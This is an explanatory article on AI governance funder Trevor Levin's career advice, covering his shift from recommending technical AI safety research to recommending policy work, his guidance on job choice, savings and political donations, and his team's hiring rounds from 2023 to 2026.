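# Trevor Levin on talent needs and careers in AI governance and policy

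## Who Trevor Levin is and why he came to favour policy careers

AI governance is work on the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use advanced AI. Technical safety research aims to make AI systems themselves behave as intended. Trevor Levin's job is funding US AI policy work, and he has written since 2022 about which of these fields people should enter. He first urged most newcomers to try technical research, but within a year he was recommending governance to most of them.

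People do governance work in several kinds of institution. Some work in the US executive branch, as Dean Ball did. Statecraft interviewed Ball shortly after Ball left the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he was a senior adviser on AI. Others work for Congress, where there are already many bills. A writer for IDDP, an institute at George Washington University, had spent three years in Congress and recalled dozens of relevant proposals there in early 2023, when much of the press thought legislators were behind on AI.

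Think tanks develop proposals from outside government. Competition to join them can be strong, judging by the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), which introduced the latest cohort of a policy fellowship. Advocacy groups press officials more directly, as Americans for Responsible Innovation did with policy memos for the Trump administration and Congress. AI companies have their own policy interests and also pay for outside work. More than 400 people and organisations answered the call for proposals behind OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, a programme with $1 million in grants and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models.

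Funders employ grantmakers to find, investigate and recommend projects to support. One such funder is Levin's employer, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It was an early backer of the Institute for Progress, a think tank whose work includes AI.

### Career and writings

According to Open Philanthropy, Levin took a degree in social studies at Harvard and worked as an assistant project manager at CAMBA Housing Ventures, a nonprofit housing developer. He later enrolled in Harvard's joint programme in law and public policy. He was also co-president of Harvard's group for effective altruism (EA), a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good. He ran governance programmes for two student organisations, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment. In the summer of 2022 he was a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).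 He then co-founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which runs courses, outreach and research programmes for university students interested in AI risk.

He joined Open Philanthropy in June 2023, after considering law school or finishing his master's instead. He has worked there mainly on US AI policy grants and the strategy behind them. Coefficient Giving lists him as Program Officer, AI Governance & Policy, but that title may be out of date. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney took charge of US AI policy in July 2026, and the AI Governance & Policy team became "AI Governance & International Policy".

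Most of what Levin has written about careers is on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site, where he posts as "tlevin". It consists of about a dozen full posts, some quick takes (short, informal posts) and well over a hundred comments, many of them replies to other people's arguments. He also posts on LessWrong, a related forum, and in June 2026 he published an essay on AI timelines and career decisions on Multiplier, a Substack newsletter. His EA Forum profile carries the notice "Posting in a personal capacity unless stated otherwise", so his remarks there are evidence of his own views, not his employer's policy.

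### The 2022 case for technical research

At the end of June 2022, Levin (2022) argued in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* that far too few people were working on the technical problem of AI safety. He estimated that 100 to 200 people worked on it full time. A commenter called Gavin thought this was a serious undercount and guessed 350 full-time equivalents, but the field was tiny by either estimate. Levin replied by going through Gavin's older tally, which counted 41 people at a Berkeley research centre whose entire staff, including visitors, numbered 24.

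He argued that people cannot tell whether they would be very good at something until they try it. Those who do well in policy or philosophy tend to be good systematic thinkers generally, so they have some chance of being good at technical research too. Because careers differ enormously in how much good they do, he added that a person deciding what to try should list the things they might be very good at, with the most valuable first, and work down the list, crossing out an option only on good evidence.

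Levin put technical research at the top because, he claimed, everything else depended on it. Policy work and community-building could matter a great deal, but only if researchers eventually solved the problem of making AI systems do what people want. So even a small chance of being very good at technical research justifies trying it for a few months. For the field as a whole, he reasoned that if technical research is more than ten times as valuable as policy and philosophy work, adding 0.01% to the first beats adding 0.1% to the second.

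Levin was about 90% confident that more EAs should be planning technical careers and about 70% confident that over half of those early in their careers should try one. He was less sure of the second claim because he worried that only a handful of "super-geniuses" could make progress, in which case a merely excellent recruit would add almost nothing. He thought people could skip the trial if they had clear evidence of weak quantitative ability or good reason to expect exceptional success elsewhere. But he thought people excused themselves too easily, often because they compared themselves with the few researchers they had met and settled into being "policy people". He included himself in this criticism. He had chosen policy because it interested him, he wrote and talked well, and he was a US citizen, and he judged these reasons insufficient to skip the trial.

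Levin estimated that delaying a policy career by a year would reduce its lifetime impact by 10 to 20%, if transformative AI was about 20 years off and a person could expect around four promotions in that time, each roughly tripling their impact. Benjamin Todd, who has long written about careers for the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, pointed out that Levin was treating a 20-year median as a certainty. Todd estimated the loss at 6.6%, assuming a 5% chance of transformative AI arriving each year and productivity growing 30% a year until it reached 100 times its starting level.

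The more damaging criticism came from Locke_USA, a forum user with over three years in policy work. Locke guessed that only a few dozen people were doing relevant, high-quality AI policy work, and doubted that someone able to do either job should become the 200th technical researcher instead of the 25th person in applied policy. Locke was unsure of the figure of 25 but very sceptical of any above 75. Locke added that months of private study would do little for a policy career and could leave an odd gap on a CV. Levin accepted much of this. He edited the post to recommend the trial to "the plurality" of early-career EAs instead of "most", and withdrew the advice that people seeking influence in government should spend months on technical material.

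Locke also disputed that everything depends on the technical solution, arguing that somebody has to adopt a solution once it exists, and that in nuclear weapons safety, available fixes had gone unused for decades. Alignment research also would not stop a person from deliberately using a powerful system to do harm. Levin answered with an argument he had heard from a policy sceptic, that the leading companies do not want to die and so would adopt any method that provably worked. Locke replied that this requires everyone to see the danger, trust the fix and have time to talk it over, and that none of this would be safe to assume in an international crisis. By 4 July Levin agreed that he had "probably been over-anchoring on this model".

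So technical research's top place was in doubt within a week of publication. Levin mentioned in the same exchange that he was still planning a career in governance.

### The reversal of May 2023

On 27 May 2023 Levin added a note to the post saying that he no longer endorsed it. He now thought most early-career EAs should be trying to contribute to AI governance through research, policy work, advocacy or something else. The exceptions were people with "outlier alignment research talent" and those who would do unusually well in another path, given their strengths and what they enjoy.

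The main change was in his view of tractability, or how much progress extra work in a field is likely to bring. Governance and policy now seemed more tractable to him than before, and alignment research less so. He kept the rule of starting from the most important option and dropping it only for good reasons of fit, but that option was now governance instead of technical research. The exceptions were now for exceptional researchers rather than people exceptionally good at policy.

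Levin gave no evidence in the note for either change in tractability, though the whole reversal rests on them. Growing public interest may explain part of it. In another comment from 2023, he credited ChatGPT, GPT-4 and public statements about AI risk with raising public interest in AI safety, and governments are easier to influence on subjects that voters and journalists have noticed. But he did not draw that connection himself, and it would not explain why alignment research had come to look harder.

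He joined a governance funder the following month, which gives some reason to suspect that the job influenced his advice. But he had been heading for governance all along, even when he was telling most other people to try something else first. In 2023 he brought his general advice into line with his own plans.

Two months after the note, a commenter called CEvans asked Levin whether recommending a large shift of people in one direction, then changing his mind a year later, showed the kind of uncertainty that calls for spreading people across many problems. Levin agreed that people should think through priorities for themselves, but said that having been wrong did not change his views much. He argued that following the 2022 advice would still have been a better use of time, even for a governance career, than nearly anything except AI governance work itself. He added that plenty of technical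 projects would have been more useful than the median governance project.

This defence is weaker than it sounds because it compares technical study with everything except governance work, while the people Locke was worried about could have done governance work instead. Levin's last point is stronger, and it qualifies the new advice as much as the old. If projects within each field vary that widely, the choice of field matters less than either version of the post suggests.

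### How much is better US policy worth?

Levin's view of the stakes is clearest in a later dispute over numbers. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in AI grantmaking, how they valued different goods. He kept 50 of the 61 responses, discarding the others mostly because the respondent had failed a comprehension check. The unit of value was one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS, which trains people for alignment research. Respondents used this unit to value $1 million in the hands of a smart grantmaker who shared their values, and the median answer implied that one researcher was worth $125,000. Alexander warned that the results were only a very rough starting point.

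Going by their median answers, respondents valued a 5% improvement in US AI policy about as highly as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, 32.5 "good video explainers" or 13 technical AI academics. Levin thought this was far too low, because the United States can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies and for many key hardware inputs, and it has a $6 trillion budget and the world's most powerful military. He admitted his own bias but wrote that the respondents were "massively overrating the importance of the alignment community relative to the US government".

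If he meant that technical people had favoured their own field in their ratings, the survey offers little support for that. Alexander compared respondents who had policy experience with those who had technical experience, and the difference was too small to be interesting. But the sample had only 50 people, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Alexander mostly agreed with Levin but countered that the best AI think tanks were asking for grants of $2 million to $5 million and seemed fairly influential, so a grantmaker with $8 million might be able to improve policy by 5%. In that case, $8 million would be worth as much as the improvement, because it could buy it. This argument is about the price of better policy, which can be far below its value, just as clean water is worth far more than a household pays for it. The argument doesn't weaken Levin's broader position. If $8 million can improve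 the policy of the most powerful government on earth that much, more people and money should go into policy work. Whether it can depends on how influential the think tanks are, which another commenter asked about.

Another reply was that "5%" had no clear meaning. If the government's competence on extreme AI risks is close to zero, the commenter argued, then 5% of it is next to nothing, and 32.5 video-makers could easily do better. The survey had defined it as a shift in the range of possible US AI policies that moved the centre from the 50th-percentile outcome to the 55th, by each respondent's own idea of a good outcome. The commenter thought this definition was an improvement but would probably still have chosen the video-makers, because they saw little difference between outcomes so close together.

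That reply seriously weakens Levin's objection as he put it. The budget and the army show how much could depend on US policy overall, but not how much better the 55th-percentile policy is than the 50th, and he offered no estimate of his own to replace the one he rejected. It is still plausible that the respondents undervalued government, but no one knows by how much.

The objection also doesn't establish how much one more policy recruit is worth. At $125,000 each, $8.1 million comes to about 65 technical researchers. Another participant worked out that the same five points equalled 93 typical policy people, or four and a third extraordinary ones. On these figures, a typical policy person was worth about 0.7 of a technical researcher, and an extraordinary one about 15. If Levin is right that five points are worth far more than 65 researchers, then either policy people are worth more than the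 respondents believed, or it takes many more than 93 of them to gain five points. Which of these is true depends on tractability, which he had changed his mind about in 2023.

One commenter, who seemed to work at MATS, thought the survey had offered the wrong types of policy people, because one type was badly underqualified compared with the technical researchers and the other was far overqualified. The commenter would have preferred someone with no special connections who had worked in government long enough to know how it works, and thought one such person was worth more than ten of the junior policy researchers on the list.

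## How Levin advises people to choose and prepare for a policy career

Levin thinks someone who accepts his case for governance can still choose the wrong job, even when several options look good, though friends often tell people in this position that they can't go wrong.

### Choosing between good options

He made the argument in a comment on *EA cause areas are likely power law distributed too*, an EA Forum post about a mistake newcomers make. They hear that some ways of doing good are many times better than others, and that researchers have already worked out which problems matter most. Some conclude that any problem on the recommended list will do. But if impact varies that much in general, it may vary just as much within the list, and nobody knows in advance which problem is best.

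Levin applied this to individual jobs. Reassuring a friend who is choosing between decent jobs does no harm when the stakes for other people are low, but in high-impact work a bad choice leaves other people worse off. He guessed that a job at the 99th percentile of a person's options is "orders of magnitude worse" than one at the 99.9th, so taking it means giving up more than 90% of one's impact. He added that even taking the second-best option likely means giving up most of it.

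We can test these guesses with a Pareto distribution, a common model for very unequal quantities such as wealth. In this model, the share of options with an impact above x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest impact and a lower α means greater inequality. The 99th percentile is then m × 100^(1/α), and the 99.9th is m × 1000^(1/α), which is 10^(1/α) times as large. If several options are drawn independently, the chance that the best is more than twice as good as the runner-up is 2^(−α), however many options there are.

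| α | 99.9th percentile compared with 99th | Impact lost by taking the 99th | Chance that the second-best option loses over half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 99% | 71% |
| 1 | 10 times | 90% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 4.6 times | 78% | 35% |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 68% | 25% |

Levin's 90% requires an α of 1 or lower, and "orders of magnitude" in the plural requires about 0.5. These values are extreme, since a distribution with an α of 1 or below has no finite average. His claim about the second-best option is weaker than the one about percentiles, because at α = 1 it is as likely to be false as true. The 99.9th percentile also means little unless a person has something like a thousand options, and most people are choosing between three or four.

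Levin gave no data on how much jobs differ in impact. Estimates from other fields may exaggerate the differences, because errors in measuring impact spread the results out. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, an analysis of global health programmes, warns about this. The same problem arises when comparing jobs by estimated impact, because the top estimate may be higher than the others partly because of error.

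A weaker version of the argument still holds. Even at α = 2, a person who settles for the 99th percentile loses about two thirds of their possible impact, which justifies a lot of extra searching and comparing. Levin accepted that people have limited time to think and will make mistakes, and wanted them to treat themselves with some compassion. He suggested that friends call the choice exciting and difficult, and offer to help think it through.

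In 2023, Levin used a spreadsheet to help him decide between the Open Philanthropy job, law school and finishing his master's. He gave each option a column and each argument he heard a row, with points for how strongly the argument supported each option. One argument was that studying delays full-time work, where most of a person's impact happens. He thought this argument very strong and gave the job 10 points, the master's 3 and law school 0, since the master's would take one more year and law school three. Another was that legal knowledge is useful in policy work, for which he gave law school 5 points and the other two options 0. These two rows add up to 10 points for the job, 5 for law school and 3 for the master's.

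Levin said he wouldn't take the sum as a final answer, though he didn't explain why. He found the spreadsheet useful in other ways. He had noticed that the last few arguments he heard always seemed the most important, and having all of them in one place corrected for that. He could also check whether a new adviser was only repeating an argument he had already counted. And it helped him resist letting one seemingly decisive argument settle everything. He preferred "cluster thinking", which means weighing many separate considerations together.

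Second place depends on the 3 points Levin gave the master's for the first argument, which is a good reason to distrust the sum. If those points had tracked the length of the delay, the master's would have scored nearly 7, because it takes one year and law school takes three. That would put the master's ahead of law school. Perhaps Levin thought the first year of delay did the most harm, or perhaps the 3 was a rough guess.

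A more basic problem is that the scale stops at 10. If one job is a hundred times better than another, as Levin's argument about percentiles implies, no row can show it. The contents of the rows also depend on whom the person happens to talk to. Levin sometimes raised a score from 4 to 5 because somebody made a familiar argument persuasively, which reintroduces a little of the double-counting.

Advisers who don't know a person well will mostly offer general arguments, so a spreadsheet like this can easily leave out whether the person would be good at the job. Levin seems to have noticed this gap later. In a 2025 quick take, he wrote that the most helpful parts of career conversations often came from asking about someone's strengths and weaknesses and the kinds of work they had enjoyed. He recalled a couple of conversations, one as the adviser and one as the advisee, that had gone in circles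 for over 20 minutes until somebody raised these topics. He suspected that people in EA had usually already thought hard about which job mattered most and which would best build their skills and reputation, but had neglected personal fit, or how well they would do in the job.

Two remembered conversations are weak evidence, and the first 20 minutes may have helped prepare for what followed. But Levin had also experienced losing enjoyment in his work. In a comment on burnout, he described how, around the end of 2022, he came to resent work he had loved a month or two before. On 24 November he had taken his first full day off since 10 July. He was still fairly productive some of the time, but he had stopped looking into new projects or talking to people who did the work he wanted to do. If enjoyment affects ambition that much, leaving it out of the comparison could be a serious mistake.

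### Keeping options open

Levin has heard people in and around EA rule out jobs because of low salaries, sometimes with embarrassment. In *Having a savings target seems important* (2025), he suggested that people with high salaries work out in advance how much money they would need to take a valuable but badly paid job, and save that amount. His examples were working in the public sector for three years at half their current salary, or funding their own project for a year. These savings would be in addition to the usual emergency fund of three to six months' expenses.

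Here is how that might work for someone who takes home $90,000 a year and wants to be able to spend three years in government on $45,000. The figures are invented and leave out investment returns.

| | Spending $60,000 a year | Spending $52,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall over three years in government | $45,000 | $21,000 |
| Emergency fund (six months' spending) | $30,000 | $26,000 |
| Savings target | $75,000 | $47,000 |
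| Saved each year before the move | $30,000 | $38,000 |
| Time needed to reach the target | 2.5 years | about 15 months |

Levin pointed out that cutting spending both lowers the target and speeds up the saving, which is why cutting it by $8,000 halves the wait. He also hoped a target would help people worry less about money. He had been unemployed for about six months after graduating, and realised he still felt insecure partly because he had never decided how much would be enough.

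A commenter called Cullen doubted that people with Levin's concerns could feel financially secure so easily. Cullen argued that someone who thinks all day about AI catastrophes, pandemics, war with China and authoritarian takeover will struggle to believe that well under $1 million would protect them. Cullen added that saving six months of expenses made sense in the past century's economy, but automation could put office workers out of a job for much longer. Another commenter replied that many of these scenarios would also bring rapid growth and soaring share prices, so savers could end up richer.

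That answer may hold for automation, at least for people who own shares, but it doesn't much help someone who needs to leave a country after an authoritarian takeover. Cullen's objection is a good argument against expecting a modest savings target to bring lasting security. It is a much weaker argument against the target's other purpose, which is to let someone take a job at half pay, because the cost of doing so for three years is easy to predict and save for.

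Even a small political donation can close off government jobs. DanielFilan (2025), in *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, passed on a warning from people in AI governance that some had accidentally ruled themselves out of policy positions by giving less than $10. Donations to US candidates are public, and an administration may not want to hire someone who gave to the other party. A $3 donation does almost nothing for the candidate, so the possible harm to the donor's career can easily outweigh the benefit.

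Levin agreed the next day, and thought the threshold should probably be much higher than $100 for people actively pursuing policy careers. But he also listed cases in which a donation would do little harm to someone's career. Some people have already given to the same party, although larger and more recent donations do slightly more harm. Others have no realistic prospect of working for an administration of the other party, perhaps because they lack the people skills for any federal job or have criticised that party in posts and articles that anyone can find. His last exception was people who couldn't stomach serving the other party, but he urged them to consider whether they could manage a few years for an amazing opportunity.

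Levin's warning about political donations seems to matter most for people who hope to become political appointees. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, shared an essay by an unnamed acquaintance who had asked several experts how donations affect careers. The essay distinguishes about 4,000 political appointees, whom an administration picks partly for loyalty, from about 2.4 million civil servants, who normally stay on when the government changes. The acquaintance had heard that someone lost a fairly important appointment because of a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years earlier, but knew of no such story from the civil service. For civil service jobs, the acquaintance guessed that giving Democrats more than $10,000 made it about 20% harder to get hired under the Trump administration. These are one person's estimates, based on conversations.

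People also disagree about how long the damage lasts. In a discussion of *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, a post about a politician behind a New York AI bill, one participant claimed that the effect on careers fades very quickly, if it exists at all. Another called this irresponsible advice for anyone seriously considering government, and said people working there had confirmed that the Trump administration was illegally checking for past support of Democrats. In his own comment, Levin sided with the second participant and accepted that small donations from several elections ago can still cause trouble.

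According to the essay that Stein-Perlman shared, a public link to EA or AI safety might be a bigger barrier than party affiliation, and had been a barrier under Biden too. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, September 2026) described attacks on the movement by several officials, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. These attacks make that barrier more plausible but don't show how agencies choose staff.

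Keeping every career option open also means missing some opportunities. The essay's example is Dean Ball, who built a reputation and a network at conservative institutions before joining the White House, and in doing so gave up any realistic chance of serving a Democratic administration. The author argued that the best opportunities in Washington go to people who have already established themselves there, which takes 6 to 12 months of effort. By this reasoning, someone who avoids donations but never starts building a policy career has kept very few options open.

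### Learning the work

Levin's advice on building expertise is for people starting almost from scratch, including students who want to do it as part of a course. Levin set out five steps:

1. Find perhaps five to ten people, inside and outside EA, who know a fair amount about the topic. Talk to the least intimidating first and leave the busiest experts until last.
2. Keep notes during these conversations on anything confusing, any new ideas or connections, and any opinion that keeps coming up. One of these may become a first project.
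3. Write down what should happen, in as much detail as possible. The proposal should name who ought to act, such as a government agency or a funder, and should cover what could go wrong and how to deal with it.
4. Treat the proposal as a hypothesis. Decide what would prove it wrong, then look for that evidence in the literature and by asking experts to criticise the draft. Revise the proposal or scrap it.
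5. Publish something. If the proposal failed, an explanation of why the topic is a dead end will do, or a note on the factual question that many proposals turn out to depend on.

Publishing brings in more feedback and shows others that the writer has thought about the subject. Levin admitted that in his own past efforts he had talked and formed opinions a lot, but had gone into too little detail and published too little.

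One of those efforts, from the summer of 2022, when he was also a fellow at GovAI, looks like a good example. Levin looked into whether countries other than the US and UK could take in more Chinese scientists and engineers, to slow China's AI progress without speeding up America's. A suitable country needed a friendly enough climate and a large enough AI industry to attract the migrants, but not an industry so large that the move would defeat the purpose. It also needed immigration rules that campaigners had some chance of changing. Drawing partly on GovAI survey work, Levin found five plausible candidates: Canada, Switzerland, France, Australia and Singapore.

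He also noted that some of the migrants would otherwise have gone to the US, so the policy might slow AI overall but narrow the West's lead over China. Whether the idea is good therefore depends on whether AI's overall speed or the West's lead matters more. Levin thought opinion had recently moved towards caring more about overall speed, which made the idea look better.

That is close to what his fifth step asks people to publish, but he only summarised the work in a 2023 forum comment and offered to share the draft, by then somewhat outdated, in private. The comment gives his conclusion but not enough detail to check how he ruled countries out. Narrowing the choice to five countries also falls well short of his third step, which calls for a single named agency taking a specific action.

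Another forum user recommended getting a job in policy, because people inside government can see which information is missing and have experts close at hand. Levin agreed that people can learn how institutions and their politics work in almost any policy job. But he passed on a caution from a fairly senior policy person, who disliked the idea of taking any job, getting promoted and waiting for the moment to save the day. This person wanted people to learn as much as they could about their part of government and, ideally, to share what they learned. The advice fits Levin's fifth step well, although officials often can't publish what they know.

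Levin also thinks people underrate specialisation. A large funder or a whole movement can divide its resources among many causes, but Levin argued that an individual gains a great deal from reaching the frontier of one field. He doubted that two 20-hour jobs in different causes would often achieve more than one 40-hour job. People can commit to a cause while staying modest about whether it is the best one and avoiding burning bridges.

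Levin's own reversal in 2023 shows the risk of specialising, since anyone who had followed his earlier advice to specialise in technical research would already have been well into it. Specialising is still worthwhile, because a person who never gets past the basics is of limited use in any field. But it makes sense to put extra effort into the choice beforehand and to prefer skills that are useful in more than one job.

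Levin recommended *One Year in DC* (2025) as a guide to the daily work. It is a post from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, by someone who had moved to Washington straight after university. He thought it captured many important features of US policymaking and picked out several of its lessons. One was that policy has no efficient market, so a huge problem may have nobody working on it while dozens of people work on a minor one. Another was that congressional staff vary enormously. A good staffer who likes an idea will find the right co-sponsors and work out where it fits in the legislative process, while others have no idea what is going on.

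The author also found that dull work gets results. One colleague had sent hundreds, perhaps thousands, of public records requests to state and local bodies such as port authorities, looking for hostile foreign influence over infrastructure. The author spent months phoning state environmental departments about a type of flexible permit. The work was miserable, but the author believed it contributed to an executive order and a new law. By contrast, many think-tank staff prefer attending panels and conferences to meeting with congressional offices, and the author considered this a poor way to change policy.

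This account covers one person's unusually lucky first year. The author acknowledged that Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress within months of the move, which made it easier to advance ideas the author cared about. The same phone calls might have achieved nothing under a different government. Still, the lesson about dull work fits Levin's insistence on detailed proposals, because people have to know how the permits work before they can suggest a better rule.

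Levin also favors modest, specific requests in advocacy. The "Overton window" is the range of ideas that people in politics take seriously, and some campaigns make radical demands in the hope of widening it. In a 2024 quick take, Levin argued that parts of the AI safety community relied on this idea too much, because busy policymakers quickly judge proposals by how credible they seem, and a radical demand can make its supporters and their allies look unreasonable. He thought the window metaphor hid this danger, since people don't accidentally shut a window while trying to open it. He thought the more effective people in Washington looked for small wins that were good in themselves and left less to ask for later. He acknowledged that the best mix might include both approaches, and said he didn't know of much systematic evidence either way.

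One commenter gave some evidence for the other side. Experiments on anchoring have found that an extreme opening figure pulls later judgements towards it, and some research on protest movements suggests that radical activists increase public support for moderate demands, though other studies suggest the opposite. The commenter also thought some lawmakers might be hiding their real views on AI until somebody else spoke first. Levin called the reply "pretty compelling". It does weaken his general claim, but a congressional staffer deciding whose calls to return is in a different position from a shopper looking at an inflated original price or a member of the public watching a protest. Newcomers to policy depend heavily on those calls being returned, so they have more reason than established campaigners to start with the small wins.

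## Whom Levin's team tried to hire, 2023 to 2026

Levin's team has needed more staff for as long as he has worked there. Its job adverts show whom the team wanted and how that changed, though they are the employer's documents, not statements of his views.

### Private searches and the 2023 round

Luke Muehlhauser, who had led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy since about 2019, put off hiring for several years. He explained in *AMA* (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023), a question-and-answer session with EA Forum users about a large hiring round, that his priorities had kept shifting and he thought it risky to recruit people for jobs that might soon disappear. By 2022 he had so much work that he had to recruit anyway, and he hired Levin, Alex Lawsen and Julian Hazell through a couple of private rounds. He wished he had started growing the team by 2021.

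Ajeya Cotra, who led the funder's technical AI safety work, pointed out in *New roles on my team* that private rounds take much less organising than big public ones. But private rounds mostly reach people the recruiters or their contacts already know. They also brought in some people without long careers. Levin had paused a graduate degree the year before. Hazell (2026) recalled in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that this was his first full-time AI safety job after graduate school, and that he took it partly because nobody else was offering him one and his savings were running out.

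In autumn 2023, Open Philanthropy publicly advertised more than 20 posts, mostly in AI and biosecurity, including three roles in AI governance. Generalist grantmakers needed strong analytical skills and the ability to write quickly and clearly, but no particular degree or amount of work experience. A technical specialist, perhaps a chip engineer or an information security expert, would fund work such as testing AI models and monitoring the hardware that runs them. The third role was to lead grantmaking for US policy advocacy and direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year.

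Open Philanthropy had two kinds of candidate in mind for the advocacy job. One was an AI governance professional who understood US policymaking at least moderately well and had the humility to learn from experienced advocates. The other was a Washington veteran with a record of changing policy, who might never have worked on AI but knew a good deal about its existential risks.

Levin described the gap himself that December, after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. A forum user had argued that people worried about AI neglected public communication. Levin replied that Open Philanthropy was keen to fund such work but had taken a while to get staff who could judge it. He invited people with backgrounds in advocacy, politics or communications to apply, even though the round had closed. The team was still short of this expertise in January 2026, when it posted *Program Officer/Senior Program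 Officer, Strategic Communications*, a Coefficient Giving advertisement for a grantmaker to build up the field's communications skills.

### Washington veterans in 2025

By early 2025 the team had nine members, and Levin led its US policy work. According to a copy of an advert on the jobs site Rise, Open Philanthropy wanted a policy adviser with 5 to 10 years' relevant experience, or a senior adviser with at least 10. The new hire would report to Muehlhauser or Levin, depending on seniority, and direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year.

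Open Philanthropy now wanted the veteran of the two candidates it had imagined in 2023. The ideal candidate had driven federal policy change, from inside the executive branch or Congress or from a think tank or advocacy group that worked closely with officials. Familiarity with AI policy was now only a preference. Someone who had worked on other technology policy, or who learned new subjects quickly, could be a strong candidate without it.

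Levin would have been an unusual applicant for this job. None of the earlier posts in his official biography was in the federal government, and he had been a grantmaker for less than two years. The advert makes sense if the team already had people like him, who knew the arguments about AI risk, but lacked people whom Washington officials knew and trusted.

The next search, for one or two more advisers, closed in October. Coefficient Giving's *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy* asked for similar experience, but also for a commitment to bipartisan approaches, and it welcomed people from a range of political backgrounds. The initial goals no longer included supporting international governance frameworks, but now included evaluating AI systems for national security risks. Recruits who preferred to advise colleagues and build coalitions could now choose to do little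 grantmaking.

Republican control of Washington is a likely reason for the new emphasis, and the team already had trouble finding conservative projects to fund. Shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures, the funder's main financial partner, did not consider itself the right donor for some right-of-centre AI advocacy. He said other donors had millions available for it, but his team had found few opportunities that seemed good enough "despite years of searching". Advisers with Republican contacts might find or help create more.

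The named manager was now Melanie Harris, a senior AI policy adviser. A recruit could instead report to another member of the team who worked on US policy, so Levin may still have been managing people.

The team also lacked people to support its leaders. *Open Phil's GCR team is growing* (Rosenfeld and maura, 2025) advertised several chief of staff jobs across the funder's work on catastrophic risks. A chief of staff advises a team leader and takes over some of the leader's projects. The jobs were for generalists and did not require technical expertise. Muehlhauser thought that not hiring a chief of staff earlier had been a serious mistake, and he had similarly regretted hiring grantmakers late.

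### Two rounds in 2026

Coefficient Giving advertised for more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists in May 2026. "Right now, our biggest constraint is people, not funding," it wrote in *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. The governance team wanted generalists, a China specialist fluent in Mandarin, an information security specialist and a chief of staff for Muehlhauser. It also wanted grantmakers for US policy and suggested three backgrounds: technical AI governance, building political coalitions, and running or funding campaigns.

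Muehlhauser (2026) argued for applying in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. He argued that if a strong candidate declined an offer, the team usually ended up with one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly worse one. Too few people had applied, so the funder extended the deadline by a week.

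A commenter, apparently Scott Alexander, who had run the grantmaking survey, doubted that the appeal was meant for most of the people reading it. Hazell had previously told him that grantmakers needed perhaps six years' experience. If so, thousands of bright people might answer a desperate call for help and then learn that the funder didn't want them. The commenter said this was the main reason he had stopped urging suitable friends to apply for such jobs.

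Muehlhauser partly disagreed with Hazell. He said that senior and specialist jobs did need several years' experience, but that generalist jobs often suited people straight out of university. He cited Levin, Hazell and two other colleagues, who he said had all moved a lot of money and contributed to strategy within 18 months. But the team could take on only so many beginners before it needed more experienced managers. Another reader pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. The examples therefore show that youth was no obstacle, but they are much less encouraging for graduates of ordinary universities.

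Alexander also asked why a shortage of grantmakers should hold up funding at all, when he could name five good organisations that could each use another $10 million. Part-time evaluators at another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, directed millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser answered that his new staff would spend most of their time working out what was missing from the field, designing a project to fill the gap and recruiting someone to run it. This takes far more time and knowledge than assessing applications. The team might therefore struggle to hire even with plenty of clever applicants, since someone who can judge a proposal well may be poor at persuading a stranger to start an organisation.

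After Caleb Watney took over US AI policy in July, the funder advertised for his new team's first grantmakers in Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. Candidates needed real depth in at least one of three areas:

- **Technical fluency:** judging frontier AI's capabilities and risks independently and explaining them to policymakers.
- **Policy entrepreneurship:** working out which organisations and ideas ought to exist, and finding people to build them.
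- **Coalition-building and political economy:** understanding how alliances form, and building support for AI governance that lasts when power changes hands.

Applicants could range from early-career to very senior. They no longer needed the long federal record that dominated the 2025 searches, but they still had to know the AI policy scene in Washington and work there in person. Policy entrepreneurship had replaced campaign experience, one of the backgrounds suggested in May, and is close to the work Muehlhauser had described to Alexander.

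It is unclear whether Levin joined this team. In May, he said in Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026) that his grantmaking had increasingly focused on US policy, so he would fit. But the summer advert named only Watney. His rank is also uncertain, because his EA Forum profile gave a more junior title than his employer did, associate program officer.

The table gives total starting pay, including the employer's retirement contribution, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

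| Round | Role | Experience | Main skills | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Generalist | No fixed minimum | Analysis, fast and clear writing | $116,000–$144,000 |
| Autumn 2023 | US advocacy lead | No fixed minimum | US policymaking, knowledge of AI risk | $144,000 |
| Autumn 2023 | Technical governance specialist | Technical background | Hardware, machine learning or security | $144,000 |
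| Early 2025 | Adviser / senior adviser | 5–10 years / 10 or more | Federal policy record, Washington contacts | $187,000 / $228,000 |
| Autumn 2025 | Adviser / senior adviser | 5–10 or more / 10 or more | As before, plus bipartisanship | $184,000 / $225,000 |
| May 2026 | US policy grantmaker | Varies by level | Technical governance, coalitions or campaigns | $152,000–$320,000 |
| Summer 2026 | US AI policy grantmaker | Early-career to very senior | At least one of the three areas above | $189,000–$280,000 |

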